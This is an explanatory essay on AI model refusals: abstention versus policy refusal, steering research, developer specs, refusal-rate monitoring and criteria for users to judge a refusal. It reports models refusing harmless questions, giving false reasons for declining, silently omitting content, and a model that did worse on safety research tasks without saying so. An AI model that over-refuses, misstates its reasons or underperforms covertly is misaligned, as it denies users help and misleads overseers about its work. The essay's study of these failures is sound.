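The tenant's assistant said it didn't know how much her landlord could charge for repainting. "I can't help with that" would have been less informative, because an assistant may decline a question it could answer. The table sorts refusals by what she could conclude if the stated reason were the real one.

| Kind of refusal | Example | What it would show if sincere |
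|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | "I don't know your state's rule on repainting." | The model has no reliable answer, though a record may |
| Missing access | "I can't open the lease you attached." | The program lacks a file, a tool or a fact about her |
| A rule against the request | "I'm not able to give legal advice." | A rule covers her question, whether or not the model knows the answer |
| Partial answer with a stated gap | "Tenants don't usually pay for normal wear. I don't know your state's limit on repainting." | She needs another source for the limit, and the rest may be right or wrong like any other answer |
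| Unstated gap | A summary of the lease that skips the clause on painting | Nothing, because she can't see that anything is missing |

An assistant abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and it gives a policy refusal when a rule forbids the request. Omitting something from an answer without saying so isn't a refusal in the ordinary sense, but it also leaves the user without help she asked for, and she has no warning to look elsewhere.

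### How abstention and policy refusal interact

The reason an assistant gives for declining is also generated text, so it may not be the real one. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the steering method described earlier to examine both behaviours inside three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

For abstention, they compared answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions about a passage that lacked the answer, mathematics problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. They then extracted the direction that the three comparisons had most in common. For policy refusal, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

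Steering towards abstention made the models decline 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered, and 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions. When asked a trivia question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was "no record" of any such person, although the answer is Cleopatra. When the researchers steered it towards policy refusal instead, it replied, "I can't provide information on that."

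Under the same policy-refusal steering, Gemma declined to answer a harmless question on the ground that the request involved "sexually suggestive" responses. A user who believed this explanation would have wrongly concluded that the question was inappropriate.

The directions for abstaining and for refusing harmful requests overlapped only partly. Steering the models away from abstention still weakened their refusals of harmful requests, even though Lim and colleagues had found the abstention direction using only harmless questions. Removing the overlap reduced this effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it. A developer who trains a model to say "I don't know" less often might therefore also change which requests it refuses.

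These changes show that an assistant can claim to lack evidence about a question it would otherwise have answered. Because they were artificial and made to small models, they don't show how often a popular assistant gives the wrong reason for declining.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI published the current edition on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in this edition mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in an August update, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

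An older edition from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has a more specific rule. If the assistant can't carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. The rule has caveats for privileged information, so the assistant need not reveal all its reasons for refusing.

That edition also commits OpenAI to being transparent with ChatGPT's users about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require other companies that build products on its models to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest edition with the previous one and found no change to the "red-line" principles, which contain this commitment.

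Anthropic makes a similar promise in its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should be open about declining a request, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It also shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that this is the best it can do.

A user of either company's assistant can therefore expect it to say when it is withholding help, but not always to explain why. These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

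### What models refuse in practice

It is usually hard for a user to tell whether a model refused because of a rule or because it lacked the information to answer. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, avoided this problem by giving models the text of Wikipedia pages and asking them to repeat it. Because the models had been given the text, a lack of information couldn't explain a refusal.

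The researchers collected 3,121 texts on 421 social issues. Most of the issues came from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 were heavily censored on the Chinese web. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a refusal would probably be due to the subject and not the style. They then gave the models the same requests repeatedly during the summer of 2025.

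Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. The Chinese model DeepSeek often refused subjects that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not. A refusal can therefore depend on which company built the assistant and which country's rules it follows.

Refusals also changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send the drugs by mail. Dai and colleagues suggest that events outside the companies may have prompted both changes, but they have no evidence of the cause.

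These rates don't measure how often users are refused needlessly, because few people ask an assistant to recite an encyclopaedia. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But in other tests, too, models and their filters blocked harmless material. Nahar and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a test in which model families varied widely in how often they refused harmless requests. Dai and colleagues cite an audit in which OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged more television violence than the programmes' age ratings would suggest.

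Unstated gaps are harder to count, because someone has to know what a complete answer would have contained. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. That report concerned research by OpenAI's own staff, so it doesn't show that assistants do the same with everyday questions, but the promises of openness are meant to rule out this kind of conduct.

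### Wording that pleases and wording that informs

Studies of how assistants should word a refusal have mostly measured what people like. Nahar and colleagues summarise the earlier studies. Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief denials with no reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues later found that people viewed refusals with explanations more favourably than direct refusals, though they still preferred the assistant to do what they asked. In a study by Pasch, people rated refusals on ethical grounds well below ordinary responses.

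Users' preference for full compliance can't show which refusals are justified, because someone who asks for a drug dose that would harm her may be just as annoyed by a refusal as someone who asks a harmless question.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that made rare refusals more satisfying were false. The researchers had chosen questions with known answers and decided in advance when the system would refuse, so it never refused because information was missing or conflicting. People can therefore be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't tell them why the system refused.

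Explaining refusals also didn't make up for the missing answers. Even when the system refused rarely and gave reasons, users were on average slightly less satisfied with its replies overall than with those of the system that never refused.

A refusal that offers an alternative could both please and inform the user. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred refusals with explanations and alternative options over plain denials. An alternative, such as the website of the office that sets a deadline, is informative if it leads the user to an answer. A suggestion to "consult a professional" may sound considerate but leaves most of the work to the user.

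Researchers could measure how informative a refusal is by asking people questions that an official record answers, varying the wording of the assistant's refusal, and counting how many people then find the record and act correctly. They could also collect satisfaction ratings, but they should count a polite refusal as a failure if it leaves people with the wrong idea.

### Why a refusal is not a verdict

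People may read a refusal as a hint that a claim is false or an act is illegal. By Goldman's reasoning, a refusal is evidence against a claim only if the assistant is more likely to refuse when the claim is false than when it is true. If a rule covers a whole subject, the assistant is equally likely to refuse either way, so its refusal doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. For example, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat the Wikipedia text on medication abortion, but the text was no less accurate afterward.

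AI assistants also have rules for reasons other than the law. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models can add restrictions that users may never see. If a town's parking chatbot is instructed to discuss only payments, it may decline to explain how to contest a ticket, even though contesting one is legal.

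Even a rule against helping with illegal acts would lead an assistant to refuse many questions about legal ones. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about things they want to do, and 10 of those things are illegal. If the assistant refuses 6 of those 10 questions and 3% of the other 990, it makes about 36 refusals, and roughly 83% of them concern something legal. These figures are invented, but harmless requests will often make up most refusals when they greatly outnumber harmful ones.

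In this example, a refusal raises the chance that the act is illegal from 1% to about 17%, but only because the example assumes a rule that follows the law fairly closely. A user who sees "I can't help with that" can't tell whether such a rule was involved. She needs the statute or a lawyer to find out what is legal. Getting an answer doesn't show that an act is legal either.

### Four criteria

A user can still rely on some refusals for the narrower purpose of learning that she hasn't received the help she asked for and where she might get it. Four criteria help her decide whether a refusal is good enough for this.

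The assistant should state the refusal. Without this, she may mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one and never look further.

The assistant should also say what kind of refusal it is giving, because that determines what the user should do next. If it couldn't open her lease, she can attach it again. If it doesn't know the rule or isn't allowed to answer, attaching the lease again won't help. Gemma's reply to the question about Cleopatra met both criteria and was still misleading, so users need some further way to test a stated reason.

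One test of a refusal is whether it holds when the user honestly rewords the question. "How long do I have to contest a parking ticket?" and "What is the deadline for contesting a parking ticket?" mean the same thing. If an assistant refuses one and answers the other, the refusal probably didn't come from a settled rule or a lasting lack of knowledge. An answer isn't more reliable because it followed a refusal, so the user should check it like any other.

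If an assistant refuses a harmless question at random 30% of the time, the chance that it refuses three equivalent wordings in separate chats is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Three refusals would therefore suggest a systematic cause, such as a rule, and there would be little point in asking a fourth time. They wouldn't show that the rule is sensible. The wordings must keep the facts and the purpose the same, or the user is asking a different question. A refusal that is stable this week may not be next month, as the changes in the summer of 2025 show.

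Finally, the refusal should direct the user to a record or a person. This criterion matters most in practice, because a correct referral is useful even if the stated reason for refusing is wrong. But an assistant can name the wrong office or invent a telephone number, so the user should find the contact details independently.

### Four cases

The table applies the criteria to four invented replies.

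| Request and reply | Stated? | Names its kind? | Stable? | Points to a record or person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting: "I don't answer questions about voting rules. Your state's election website has them." | Yes | Yes, a rule | Yes | Yes |
| Medication: "The usual starting dose is 100 mg twice a day. I can't say what you should take, because I don't have your prescription. Check the label or ask your pharmacist." | Yes | Yes, missing access | Yes | Yes |
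| Legal deadline: "I can't help with that." | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lease summary that omits the section on cleaning | No | No | Can't be tested | No |

The first reply would help the Michigan voter who asked on 21 October whether she could still register, because the state's website would tell her that she can. The reply is less convenient than a correct answer but much better than the wrong or outdated answers in October's test of seven chatbots. However, she might wrongly take the refusal to mean that registration has closed.

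The medication reply, about the blood-pressure drug labetalol, is a partial answer that states what it leaves out. The general dose may be correct, but her doctor may have prescribed a different amount. The label shows what the doctor prescribed, and the pharmacist can answer other questions. If she thinks she has taken too much, she should call a doctor or poison centre at once rather than test the assistant's wording. OpenAI's red-line principles for ChatGPT include easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, so a flat refusal in that situation would seem to fall short of the company's own standard.

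In the parking ticket example, a user who is told "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the assistant lacks the town's rule or has a rule against answering legal questions. When she asks again in equivalent words, it answers "28 days", so the refusal was also inconsistent. Neither reply is a good reason to act. The deadline is probably on the ticket, and if it isn't, the town's parking office can tell her.

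The lease summary fails because it contains no refusal for the tenant to examine. The model may have skipped the section, or the program may never have sent it to the model. OpenAI's 2025 Spec acknowledges that a ChatGPT user may not know which parts of a very long conversation the model can still access. Asking "Did you leave anything out?" might prompt a correction, but the tenant would still have to check a reply of "no."

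She can find the gap by comparing the summary with the lease's headings. If the lease has 14 numbered sections and the summary covers 13, she should read the missing one herself. The comparison takes a minute or two and doesn't depend on the assistant's account of its own work. It won't reveal a clause missing from a section the summary covers, so she should also read in full the sections the $600 depends on, including those on cleaning, painting and the deposit.
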